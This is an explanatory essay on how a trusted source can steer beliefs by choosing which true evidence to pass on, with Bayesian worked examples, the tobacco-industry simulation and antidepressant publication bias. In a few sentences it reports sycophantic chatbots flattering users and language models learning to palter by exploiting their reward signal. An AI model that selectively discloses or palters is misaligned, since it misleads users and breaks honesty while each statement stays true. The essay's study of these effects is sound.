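# How a source believed to be impartial can steer beliefs by choosing what to disclose

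## What is selective disclosure, and how does it differ from lying?

Selective disclosure means choosing which true pieces of evidence to pass on, based on the effect they are expected to have, and leaving out the rest. People learn much of what they know about medicine, science and politics from sources such as doctors, newspapers, search engines, social feeds and chatbots, and none of these can pass on everything. The choice of what to include affects what people believe, even when every item is accurate.

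An advisor reads two headlines about vaccine safety each morning and passes one on to a friend, who follows no other news on the subject. One morning, the first headline reports a new study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and the second reports that a child had a severe allergic reaction to this year's flu shot. Both are true, and the advisor passes on the second. There is little to object to if the advisor chose by tossing a coin, but there is more to object to if the advisor would have picked the allergic reaction every time. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) is the source of these headlines and uses the same set-up to model a chatbot that flatters its user.

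### The terms

The state of the world is the fact in question, here whether the vaccine is safe or dangerous. The friend is the learner, who does not know the state and forms a belief about it. Evidence is anything more likely to appear in one state than in the other. Reports of severe reactions are more common if a vaccine is dangerous, but safe vaccines produce some too, so a single headline can't establish whether the vaccine is safe.

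A disclosure rule is the procedure, possibly random, that the advisor uses to choose what to show. Under the impartial rule, the advisor picks at random, regardless of which conclusion the items support. This differs from giving both sides equal space. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) give an example in which one observation in five has the value 9 and the other four have the value 4, so the true average is 5. If one advocate shows only 9s and an opponent shows only 4s, in equal numbers, an audience that averages what it sees arrives at 6.5, even though every number shown is genuine.

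A naive learner reasons correctly from each item but assumes that the advisor follows the impartial rule. An informed learner knows that the advisor may be selecting and allows for it, for instance by giving less weight to an alarming headline from someone who seems to like them. Naivety in this sense is a mistake about the source and doesn't imply a lack of intelligence. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) uses a closely related idea, the "naive belief", which is what a person would believe if they assumed that the other side had disclosed the result of every experiment it ran.

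### Bayes's rule in odds form

To say how far a headline should move the learner, one needs Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. If the learner thinks "safe" and "dangerous" equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1. After an item of evidence,

new odds of "safe" = old odds × (probability of the item if safe ÷ probability of the item if dangerous).

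Suppose a reassuring headline appears with probability 3/5 if the vaccine is safe and 2/5 if it is dangerous. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so one reassuring headline moves a reader's odds that the vaccine is safe from even to 3:2, or 60 percent. A second, independent one multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, to 9:4, or about 69 percent. An alarming headline has the inverse ratio, 2/5 divided by 3/5, so it cancels one reassuring headline.

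Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds are zero at even odds, each reassuring headline adds 0.405 (the natural logarithm of 1.5), and each alarming one subtracts 0.405. A learner who trusts the source can therefore calculate their current log-odds by subtracting the number of alarming headlines from the number of reassuring ones, multiplying by 0.405, and adding their starting log-odds.

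### Two headlines a day, one passed on

Suppose the vaccine is safe. Each morning the advisor sees two independent headlines, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth, and shows the learner one. The chances are as follows for an impartial advisor and for one who favours "dangerous" and shows an alarming headline whenever there is one.

| The morning's headlines | Share of days | Impartial advisor shows an alarming one | Advisor who favours "dangerous" shows an alarming one |
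|---|---|---|---|
| Both reassuring | 36% | never | never |
| One of each | 48% | half of the time | always |
| Both alarming | 16% | always | always |
| All days together | 100% | 40% | 64% |

The 64 percent is one minus the chance that both headlines are reassuring, 1 − 0.6². Both headlines are reassuring on 36 percent of days and alarming on 16 percent, so the advisor's choice matters only on the remaining 48 percent, when there is one of each. On those days, the two headlines together should leave the learner's belief unchanged, since +0.405 and −0.405 cancel. A naive learner who starts from even odds and hears only the alarming one drops to a 40 percent belief that the vaccine is safe. Whether such errors cancel or accumulate over many days depends on what the learner assumes about the advisor.

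The advisor can find an alarming headline more often when there are more than two a day to choose from. With five, at least one is alarming on about 92 percent of days, and with ten, on more than 99 percent, although the vaccine is no more dangerous than before.

Selection can also move people toward the truth. An advisor who showed a reassuring headline whenever possible would cut the share of alarming headlines to 16 percent. In *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023) point out that textbook writers do something like this when they present the clearest work behind the best-supported view and neglect confusing or contrary results. This distorts the body of evidence, but Mohseni and colleagues still expect it to leave most students with good beliefs. It relies, however, on the writer being right about which view is best supported.

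### Lying, framing and the reader's own choices

The advisor who favours "dangerous" is not lying under the traditional definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) states that definition: to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that this person believe it to be true. The advisor believes the headline about the allergic reaction, and leaving out the autism study is not a statement. Lies of omission are therefore not lies under this definition. Some philosophers and psychologists define lying more broadly, to include any withholding of information with intent to deceive, or any deceptive message, whether true or false. Under their definitions, an advisor who deliberately steers beliefs is lying. The disagreement is about the meaning of a word and does not change the arithmetic of the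 two headlines.

Selective disclosure is closer to paltering, which means making a true statement in order to mislead. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Her reply misleads by suggesting that she hasn't seen him, and John could correct that impression by asking again. The headline about the allergic reaction misleads through the learner's assumption about how the advisor chose it, and a single such headline may do little harm. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example that is both paltering and selective disclosure, in which someone who wants to keep another person off a plane mentions real, recent plane crashes.

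Carroll and colleagues also report broad agreement that deception requires an intention to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Selective disclosure meets that requirement when the advisor knows the vaccine is safe. It does not when the advisor is convinced the vaccine is dangerous and passes on whatever supports that conviction, though the friend may hear the same headlines in both cases.

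Framing concerns how an advisor words or presents an item, while selection concerns whether the learner gets it at all. Mohseni and colleagues separate the two in their work on science journalism, where "hyperbole" means reporting an event as more extreme than it was and "extremity bias" means reporting only the extreme events, each of them accurately. Real messages often mix framing and selection. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) includes a sentence from a conservative German newspaper reporting that, in a poll on the public broadcaster ARD, only half of the respondents considered its programmes politically balanced, while 22 percent found that they leaned left. The word "only" is framing, and the sentence's omission of the 19 percent who found the broadcaster conservative is selection.

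Readers also filter information themselves when they pick congenial sources or discount unwelcome news. A person who reads one party's newspaper can at least know that others exist, whereas the friend in the example never sees the headline that the advisor dropped and may not know there was one. In practice the two kinds of filtering combine, since a reader can choose a congenial advisor who then selects further. One person can also do both. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2023) cites work showing that many partisan users of social media pick out politically congenial stories from a politically mixed range of outlets. Such users select for themselves while reading and become advisors to their followers when they share a story.

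### Steering on purpose and by accident

The tobacco industry deliberately steered beliefs about smoking. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts how in 1954 the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies and questioned the others. The paper distinguishes two methods, neither of which requires anyone to fabricate a result. In "selective sharing", the industry promotes independent research that happens to suit it. In "biased production", it pays for its own studies and publishes only those with favourable results.

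Drug companies have also withheld evidence from their own trials. Dai and colleagues cite legal filings showing that GSK concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could induce suicidal thoughts in teenagers. They add that falsifying results is less common than hiding or delaying them and typically brings harsher penalties, which gives a company with unfavorable results a reason to withhold them rather than falsify them.

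But an advisor can disclose selectively without having any view on the vaccine. Suppose the advisor only wants the friend to keep listening, and has noticed that frightening stories hold attention better than dull ones. This advisor will also pass on an alarming headline whenever there is one, on 64 percent of days. Journalists face similar pressure, as Mohseni and colleagues describe, and they break no professional norm by choosing striking events over ordinary ones, as long as their reports are accurate. Recommender systems choose and order what a user sees, and Carroll and colleagues point out that training them to maximise engagement can reward them for influencing users in ways their designers never intended. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists paltering among the behaviours that become more common when a language model learns to exploit its reward signal. The chatbot modelled by Chandra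 and colleagues aims only to validate what the user has just said, not to convince the user of anything.

An advisor's motive for withholding information helps determine who is to blame and what might change the advisor's behaviour. It doesn't change the sample the learner sees, and it can be hard for outsiders to identify. Dai and colleagues cite a count of 4,209 trials that were due to report results to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019, of which about 41 percent did so within the one-year limit. Some of the missing results were presumably unwelcome, and others may just have been late.

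### Why checking each item does not help

A fact-checker checks whether each item is true, so every headline in the example passes, on every day and under either advisor. Goel and colleagues discuss a real headline from *The Washington Post*, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". It was true because the great majority of Americans had been vaccinated by then, but it was also very useful to anyone who wanted to suggest that the vaccines did not work. Using data from a panel of more than 1.6 million American Twitter users, they looked for mainstream articles that people who shared fake news also tended to share. These articles contained storylines typical of misinformation more often than other articles from the same outlets did. This would be expected if users were picking true stories to support misleading claims, though a sharing pattern cannot prove what they intended.

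Checking for falsehoods can miss most of the content people see. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) summarises research by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand on the first three months of the COVID-19 vaccine rollout. Content flagged by fact-checkers received 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links. One mainstream headline, about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged content combined. The researchers estimate that unflagged vaccine-sceptical content reduced people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged content did. This estimate is less certain than the view counts because it extrapolates from survey experiments with 130 headlines to more than 13,000 links. It also includes the effects of suggestive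 wording, not just selective disclosure.

Examining a message more closely only partly helps to detect selective disclosure. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not the individual statements are true. When Yi gave five recent AI models a claim and a little context, the models could often work out what readers were likely to conclude, but they had much more trouble identifying how the message misled, particularly when it did so by leaving something out.

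The difficulty is greater in the two-headline example because every message is true. Over a hundred days, the advisor who favours "dangerous" will pass on about 64 alarming headlines and 36 reassuring ones about a safe vaccine. An impartial advisor reporting on a dangerous vaccine would pass on about 60 alarming headlines and 40 reassuring ones. A fact-checker could confirm every headline on both lists and be no closer to knowing which vaccine was dangerous. To find out, the fact-checker would need the headlines that the advisors left out.

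## What happens to beliefs when selected reports are taken for a fair sample?

A naive learner who hears only from the advisor who favours "dangerous" will, in time, become almost certain that the safe vaccine is dangerous. Each alarming headline multiplies the odds of "dangerous" by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. The learner gets an alarming headline on 64 percent of days and a reassuring one on the other 36 percent, so the log-odds move toward "dangerous" by an average of

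(0.64 − 0.36) × ln 1.5 = 0.28 × 0.405 ≈ 0.11 per day.

Being 99 percent confident means holding odds of 99 to 1, or log-odds of about 4.6. In this example, a learner who starts from even odds and sees the selected headlines becomes that confident in the wrong conclusion in about 40 days. Under the impartial rule, 60 percent of the headlines are reassuring and the log-odds move toward the truth by 0.20 × 0.405 ≈ 0.08 per day, so the learner takes longer, about 57 days, to become 99 percent confident in the truth.

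These figures are averages. Any one learner's belief will fluctuate from day to day, but the fluctuations matter less over longer periods. After 100 days, a typical learner has seen 64 alarming headlines and 36 reassuring ones, which gives odds of about 85,000 to 1 (1.5²⁸) against the truth. The chance that a learner has by then seen more reassuring headlines than alarming ones is well under 1 percent.

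A strong starting opinion only delays the error. Someone who starts with odds of a million to one that the vaccine is safe reaches even odds after about four months, and about 40 days later is 99 percent sure that it is unsafe.

If the vaccine really were dangerous, the same advisor would find an alarming headline on 84 percent of days (1 − 0.4²), and the naive learner would be 99 percent sure of the danger in about 17 days. The learner reaches the same conclusion whether the vaccine is safe or not, so a third person could learn nothing about the vaccine from the learner's opinion. An informed learner could still learn from the headlines by using the difference between 64 and 84 percent.

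The advisor can mislead the naive learner without selecting every day. Suppose they deliberately favour the alarming headline on a share *s* of mornings and toss a coin on the rest. Alarming headlines then make up 40 + 24*s* percent of those reported, which exceeds half when *s* is above 5/12, or about 42 percent. Below that share, the naive learner still arrives at the truth, but more slowly.

### How much choice the advisor needs

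Two headlines a day are enough here because each one is only slightly informative. More reliable evidence gives the advisor less to work with. Let each item point to the truth with probability φ, and let the advisor pick one item out of *n*. The advisor can show a misleading item unless all *n* point to the truth, which happens with probability φⁿ. A naive learner's log-odds in favour of the truth then change, on average, by

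(2φⁿ − 1) × ln(φ ÷ (1 − φ)) per item shown.

The second factor, the weight of a single item, is positive when φ is above 1/2. The direction then depends only on the first factor, which is negative when φⁿ is below 1/2.

| Chance that an item points to the truth | One item multiplies the odds by | Smallest choice that drives a naive learner to the false state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2 items |
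| 0.75 | 3 | 3 items |
| 0.9 | 9 | 7 items |
| 0.99 | 99 | 69 items |

For reliable items the threshold is roughly 0.7 divided by the error rate, so if items are wrong a tenth as often, the source needs about ten times as many to choose from. This gives some protection against a friend with two newspapers, but much less against an advisor with thousands of items.

Reliability also has a downside once the advisor has enough items to choose from. A naive learner rightly gives more weight to items from a more reliable pool, so each misleading item does more damage. With 100 items a day that are each 99 percent reliable, the advisor can find a misleading one on 63 percent of days. Showing that one item takes a learner from even odds to 99 percent confidence in the wrong answer.

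The calculation's least realistic assumption is probably that the items are independent. Seventy headlines about one study are all misleading if the study is, so an advisor with seventy of them has hardly more choice than an advisor with one. The thresholds in the table therefore refer to separate pieces of evidence, which can be far fewer than the articles or posts about them. The calculation also assumes that the advisor always favours the same side. If the advisor instead chooses facts to match whatever the learner currently believes, the data may bring the learner no closer to the truth.

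### Why more data does not correct the error

The naive learner may not notice that something is wrong, even though the headlines fit neither of the learner's hypotheses. An impartial source would send 40 percent alarming headlines if the vaccine were safe and 60 percent if it were dangerous, but the real figure is 64 percent. The learner's model is misspecified, meaning that it gives no probability to the way the data really arise.

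Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where Bayesian beliefs go in this situation. Under fairly general conditions they end up confined to the hypotheses that come closest to the actual data, even if none of them is right. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(y) is the actual frequency of each kind of observation y, and Q(y) is the frequency that a hypothesis predicts, the divergence of the hypothesis from the data is

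D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) ÷ Q(y)),

where the sum runs over all the kinds of observation. It is zero if the hypothesis predicts the frequencies exactly, and positive otherwise. In the vaccine example there are two kinds of observation, alarming and reassuring, and the two hypotheses score as follows:

- "Safe": 0.64 × ln(0.64 ÷ 0.40) + 0.36 × ln(0.36 ÷ 0.60) ≈ 0.117
- "Dangerous": 0.64 × ln(0.64 ÷ 0.60) + 0.36 × ln(0.36 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 0.003

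"Dangerous" fits better by about 0.114, the same as the daily drift calculated above. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, explain why the two numbers agree. The log-odds are a sum with one term per observation, and by the law of large numbers the average term approaches the difference between the two divergences. After *t* days, the odds of the worse-fitting hypothesis have therefore shrunk to roughly e^(−0.114*t*) times their starting value.

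More data therefore makes the naive learner more confident but no more accurate, so they are worse off after a year of this advisor's headlines than after a week. Bayes's rule doesn't correct the error, because it compares the available hypotheses and has no step for rejecting all of them.

The result also holds for more than two hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a version for infinitely many, in which belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. Several recent economics papers build on Berk's result. One of them, *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), describes it as a central theorem for learners who cannot influence the data they receive.

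Berk showed that beliefs may never converge when several hypotheses tie for closest. In the vaccine example, this happens if the advisor selects on exactly 5/12 of days, so that half of the headlines are alarming. The naive learner's log-odds then drift in neither direction, and over a long enough period the learner will be nearly certain of each answer in turn.

The learner applies Bayes's rule without error, but *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) shows that some non-Bayesian ways of updating can outperform Bayes's rule when the model is wrong. However, a learner who doesn't know that the model is wrong has no obvious reason to switch.

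The theorem also has a more reassuring side. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2019), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, consider a single learner who makes a long series of yes-or-no observations and is slightly wrong about how their frequency depends on the state of the world. If the state can take any value in a range, the learner ends up only slightly wrong about it. Suppose the friend wants to know how risky the vaccine is, on a continuous scale, and judges this from the share of alarming headlines. An advisor who selects on one day in ten raises that share from 40 percent to 42.4 percent, and the friend ends up overestimating the risk a little. An advisor who selects every day raises it to 64 percent. The error is permanent in both cases, but it is larger when the advisor selects more often.

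### When learners influence the data

So far the friend has only listened. If the learner's own actions affect what they see next, the best-fitting hypothesis can change with their behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo define a Berk–Nash equilibrium for this situation as a combination of behaviour and belief in which the behaviour is the best choice given the belief, and the belief is the closest fit to the data the behaviour produces.

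One example is an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then watches a second one. The two performances are independent, and the instructor has no influence on either. But the instructor mostly criticises poor performances, and a poor performance is usually followed by a better one because the next is likely to be closer to average. An instructor who doesn't allow for this concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and starts to criticise some above-average performances too. If undeserved criticism has almost no downside for the instructor, they end up criticising nearly everyone. The instructor's sample is skewed by their own rule about whom to criticise, even though nobody has hidden any data.

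Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) notes that this holds in many learning problems where the decision-maker considers only immediate rewards. But behaviour may not settle. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) cites work in which the beliefs of a patient learner, who experiments to earn later rewards, may never converge.

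Small errors can become much more serious when people also learn from each other. In the main model of Frick and colleagues, each person starts with some private information, then repeatedly meets others at random and sees what they chose, such as whether they bought a new product. Those choices depend on the others' beliefs and tastes. If everyone knows how tastes vary across the population, everyone eventually learns the truth. But for any possible state of the world, an arbitrarily small mistake about tastes can make everyone certain of that state, whatever the truth is.

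This happens because people see slightly more or fewer purchases than they expected and attribute the difference to the product's quality. They adjust their purchases, which creates a new difference for others to explain, and so on. Over time, their information comes more from each other's behaviour and less from anything that depends directly on the product. One such mistake is misjudging the share of fake recommenders on a review site. Only particular mistakes cause a complete breakdown, and if there are only a few possible states, a small enough mistake does no harm. Still, the reassuring result for a lone listener doesn't carry over to a group whose members learn from one another.

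### The tobacco strategy

The friend in the example has a single source. Policymakers deciding about smoking could also listen to scientists, so it is less obvious that a selective advisor could mislead them. Weatherall and colleagues built a computer simulation to test whether the tobacco industry's strategy could work under those conditions.

The scientists in the simulation compare two options. They all know that option A succeeds half of the time. Option B is slightly better, succeeding for example 55 percent of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round, every scientist who thinks B is probably better tries it a fixed number of times and shares the result with some or all of the others. Those who prefer A use A, which produces no new evidence about B, but they can still learn about B from results that colleagues share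 with them. All the scientists update their beliefs by Bayes's rule.

The policymakers run no trials. Each starts out sceptical, with a belief in B between 0 and 50 percent, and hears from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to every policymaker only those in which B happened to do badly. The propagandist invents nothing and has no effect on the scientists. Weatherall and colleagues averaged 1,000 runs for each setting, leaving out runs in which the scientists themselves failed to reach the truth.

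Without the propagandist, the policymakers reached the correct belief slightly later than the scientists did. When the propagandist was added, the policymakers became nearly certain of the wrong belief under a wide range of settings, even though the scientists, who had produced all of the evidence, agreed on the correct one.

An example shows how this is possible. Suppose 20 scientists all favour B, which succeeds 55 percent of the time, and each runs ten trials per round. About 26 percent of their studies will show B failing more often than it succeeds. A study with four successes in ten counts against B by a factor of about 1.5, the same as one alarming headline. If a policymaker listens to ten of the scientists, their full results raise the policymaker's log-odds in favour of B by about 2.0 per round on average. The propagandist passes on about five unfavourable studies per round, which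 lower the log-odds by about 3.2. Weatherall and colleagues call this a tug of war, and here the propagandist wins unless the policymaker listens to at least 16 of the 20 scientists.

Part of the propagandist's advantage comes from policymakers counting a study twice when they hear of it from both a scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues regard this as realistic, but they also ran the simulation without double counting. The propagandist then had less influence, especially over policymakers with many scientific contacts, but the pattern was similar. In the case above, a policymaker who counted each study once would need to listen to nine scientists instead of 16.

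#### Sample sizes and numbers of studies

Larger studies are less likely to mislead. If B succeeds 55 percent of the time, about 26 percent of ten-trial studies make B look like the worse option, compared with about 13 percent of 100-trial studies and fewer than one in a thousand 1,000-trial studies. A large misleading study is more convincing than a small one, which helps the propagandist, but as studies grow, misleading ones become so rare that the propagandist eventually has almost nothing to share. They also become rarer as the difference between the options grows.

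Very small studies are an exception, since adding trials to them can increase the share of misleading results. Only about 20 percent of two-trial studies point the wrong way, because nearly half are ties. Weatherall and colleagues found that when the two options are almost equally good, the exception applies to every study size they examined.

More scientists make the propagandist's job harder only if policymakers listen to the additional scientists. If the field in the example grows from 20 scientists to 50 and the policymaker still listens to ten, the scientists' pull stays at 2.0 per round while the propagandist's rises from 3.2 to 7.9. For a fixed total number of trials, policymakers do better if a few scientists run large studies than if many run small ones.

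A longer scientific debate can help either the scientists or the propagandist. Earlier work with this kind of model had found that scientists often do better if they communicate less and take longer to agree, because they are less likely to settle early on a wrong answer. Policymakers benefit from the delay only if the scientists are influencing them more than the propagandist is. A slow debate gave policymakers time to learn the truth when B was much better than A and the studies were fairly large. When the difference was small and each study had only five trials, the delay gave the propagandist more rounds to find misleading results.

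#### Paying for studies, and reporting both sides

Weatherall and colleagues also simulated biased production, in which the propagandist runs studies and publishes only those unfavourable to B. The propagandist does best by making each study as small as possible. A propagandist able to run 1,000 trials could split them into 1,000 studies of one trial each. If B succeeds 55 percent of the time, about 450 of these would be failures, and publishing only those would make it look as if B never worked. A single study of all 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish.

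Even so, Weatherall and colleagues conclude that sharing other people's results is often the better strategy, particularly if there are many scientists and the question is hard. It costs less, and nobody can dismiss the studies as industry-funded. An industry can also fund scientists whose methods already tend to give convenient answers, which the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call "industrial selection". In one of their examples, companies funded studies that tested whether certain heart drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, and the drugs did. Later studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs were killing patients.

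Journalists can have a weaker version of this effect without wanting to mislead anyone. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to cover controversial topics in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving different views roughly equal time. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who was the policymakers' only source and reported one result for B and one for A in each round. The policymakers still moved toward the truth, because results favouring B were stronger on average, but for many settings of the model they moved much more slowly than if the journalist had reported two results chosen at random. In the vaccine example, where all headlines carry equal weight, the friend would learn nothing from one headline of each kind per day.

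The simulation shows that selective sharing can mislead people who also hear from honest scientists, and under what conditions. It can't show how much selective sharing delayed tobacco regulation, and Weatherall and colleagues rely on historical work for evidence that the industry's campaign had an effect. Their simulated policymakers are also naive learners in the sense used here, because they give a study the same weight whether it comes from a scientist or the propagandist. Real policymakers may be more suspicious, though a propagandist with scientific credentials would be hard to recognise.

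### Antidepressant trials in journals and in the regulator's files

Outsiders usually cannot measure how far a real set of reports departs from a fair sample, because they do not have the missing reports. Drug trials are an exception, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance, state how it will analyse them, and submit the results, favourable or not. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Turner, Matthews and colleagues, compared these files with what doctors could read in journals about 12 antidepressants.

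The FDA had 74 trials on file, with 12,564 patients, and considered 38 of them (51 percent) positive. Journals had published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those articles (94 percent) reported a positive result. All but one of the positive trials had been published. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 had not been published, 11 had been published in a form that Turner and colleagues judged to convey a positive result, and only three had been published as negative or questionable.

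The withheld trials account for about half of the gap. If the journals had described all 51 published trials as the FDA did, 73 percent would have been positive. The rest of the gap comes from selection within trials. In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's view, the main outcome, which the company had named in advance, showed no significant benefit. The articles highlighted a favourable outcome instead, and nine of them left out the main one.

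A reader who took the journals for a fair sample would have correctly concluded that the drugs worked but overestimated how well. Across all the trials in the FDA's files, patients on the drugs did better than patients on placebo by 0.31 standard deviations. In the journals, the figure was 0.41, about a third higher. As with the learner who estimates a risk on a continuous scale, selection biases the reader's estimate, and reading more of the same journals does not correct it.

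The published articles gave little sign of what was missing. One common check is a funnel plot, which graphs each trial's result against its size and tends to look lopsided if small, unfavourable trials are absent. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* shows these plots for the published trials of the same 12 drugs, and none looks lopsided in the expected way.

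Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison, under the same title, for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive according to the FDA | 51% | 50% |
| Positive according to journals | 94% | about 70% |
| Trials without a positive result that journals reported openly | 11% | 47% |
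| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The 11 percent reflects a slight recount of the older trials, in which four of 37 were openly reported. The newer trials were about three times as large, yet half still failed to show a clear benefit. The companies therefore had plenty of unfavourable results to withhold, and the smaller gap seems to come from more open reporting. Between the two groups of drugs, medical journals began to require trials to be registered in advance, and a 2007 law made registration and the reporting of results compulsory. Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to credit these changes with much of the improvement, but add that lawsuits and publicity might have had a similar effect.

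The average hides large differences between the four newer drugs. For the two approved in 2013, journals had openly reported every trial. For vilazodone, approved in 2011, the FDA had seven trials on file, but journals had published only the two positive ones, so a doctor reading them would have seen only positive results. The estimated inflation in effect size for the four drugs together is less certain than the publication counts, because the effect size was 0.33 in both the FDA files and the journals when Turner and colleagues included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

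These comparisons cover the benefits of drugs in trials run before approval. Companies can run more trials after approval, and Dai and colleagues point out that these are not registered in advance in the same way. They cite Merck, which delayed releasing data from such trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. Doctors who know this happens may begin to discount what companies report, even when the results are complete.

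## Can a learner who knows about the selection still be steered?

A learner who knows about the selection can still be steered, but only within a limit. A naive learner can end up nearly certain that the vaccine is dangerous, whether or not it is. An informed learner's beliefs must be right on average, so the advisor can mislead them in some cases only by letting them reach the truth in others. Economists began to study informed learners around 1980, and their first results suggested that selective disclosure would hardly work at all.

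### Reading silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller can state the number, say something vague such as "at least six", or say nothing, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later. A seller with 100 apples will say so to get the highest price. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to speak up, and the same reasoning repeats down to a seller with one apple. Buyers therefore take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven", and take silence to mean an empty box.

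Economists call this argument unravelling. Grossman shows that it applies even to a monopolist who will never deal with the same customer again, and who seems to have the most to gain from misleading people. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal some of his data but not misreport it. If buyers can detect that something is missing, they adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that whatever he withheld is very unfavourable, so he does best by disclosing everything.

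Unravelling would protect the friend in the vaccine example if the advisor could pass on both headlines. An advisor who favours "dangerous" would pass on both whenever both were alarming, so the friend could infer from a single alarming headline that the other one was reassuring. But this advisor passes on exactly one headline every morning, so the friend can't distinguish a morning with two alarming headlines from a morning with one of each. Milgrom also studied a salesman who can report only a fixed number of items, and found that the salesman always reports the most favourable ones, as summarised in *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022).

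The argument also fails if the learner does not know what information the advisor has. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that affects a firm's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

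Suppose that each box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from zero to 100, and that only half of the sellers have counted theirs. Sellers who have counted fewer than about 41 apples will now stay silent, and buyers will pay a silent seller for about 41, which is the true average of all the silent sellers' boxes. If 90 percent of sellers have counted, the cut-off falls to about 24. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds that the cut-off also falls as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received any information.

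Buyers in this market pay the right price on average, but anyone who buys a box of ten apples from a seller who stays silent pays far too much. Honest sellers who have not counted their apples also lose, because their boxes hold 50 apples on average and sell for 41.

### The same headlines, read by someone who knows the rule

Now suppose the friend knows that the advisor shows an alarming headline whenever there is one. A friend who applies Bayes's rule will then weigh each headline differently than a naive learner would.

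| Headline shown | Share of days if safe | Share of days if dangerous | Effect on a naive learner | Effect on an informed learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 64% | 84% | Odds of "dangerous" × 1.5 | Odds of "dangerous" × 1.31 |
| Reassuring | 36% | 16% | Odds of "safe" × 1.5 | Odds of "safe" × 2.25 |

An alarming headline counts for less because the advisor would often have found one anyway. A reassuring headline counts for more because this advisor shows one only when both headlines are reassuring, so it carries the weight of two (1.5² = 2.25). If the vaccine is safe, the informed learner's log-odds move toward the truth by an average of

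0.36 × ln 2.25 − 0.64 × ln 1.3125 ≈ 0.12 per day.

The informed learner therefore takes about 39 days to become 99 percent confident that the vaccine is safe. The same headlines take about 40 days to make a naive learner 99 percent confident that it is unsafe.

The informed learner also does better with this advisor than with an impartial one, whose headlines move the log-odds by 0.08 per day. When the biased advisor shows a reassuring headline, the learner can infer that the other headline was reassuring too, whereas a randomly chosen headline carries no information about the one left out. The selection also helps the informed learner if the vaccine is dangerous, in which case the log-odds move by about 0.10 per day. Seeing both headlines every day would move them by 0.16.

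All of this depends on the friend assuming the right selection rule, and suspecting the wrong bias can be worse than suspecting none. If the vaccine is safe and the advisor favours "dangerous", but the friend thinks the advisor favours "safe", the friend will take every alarming headline as a sign that both headlines were alarming, and after about 11 days will be 99 percent sure that the vaccine is dangerous. Suspecting an impartial advisor can also mislead the friend. If the vaccine is dangerous and the friend wrongly thinks an impartial advisor favours "dangerous", the friend will discount the alarming headlines too heavily, and after about four weeks will be 99 percent sure that the vaccine is safe.

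### The prosecutor and the judge

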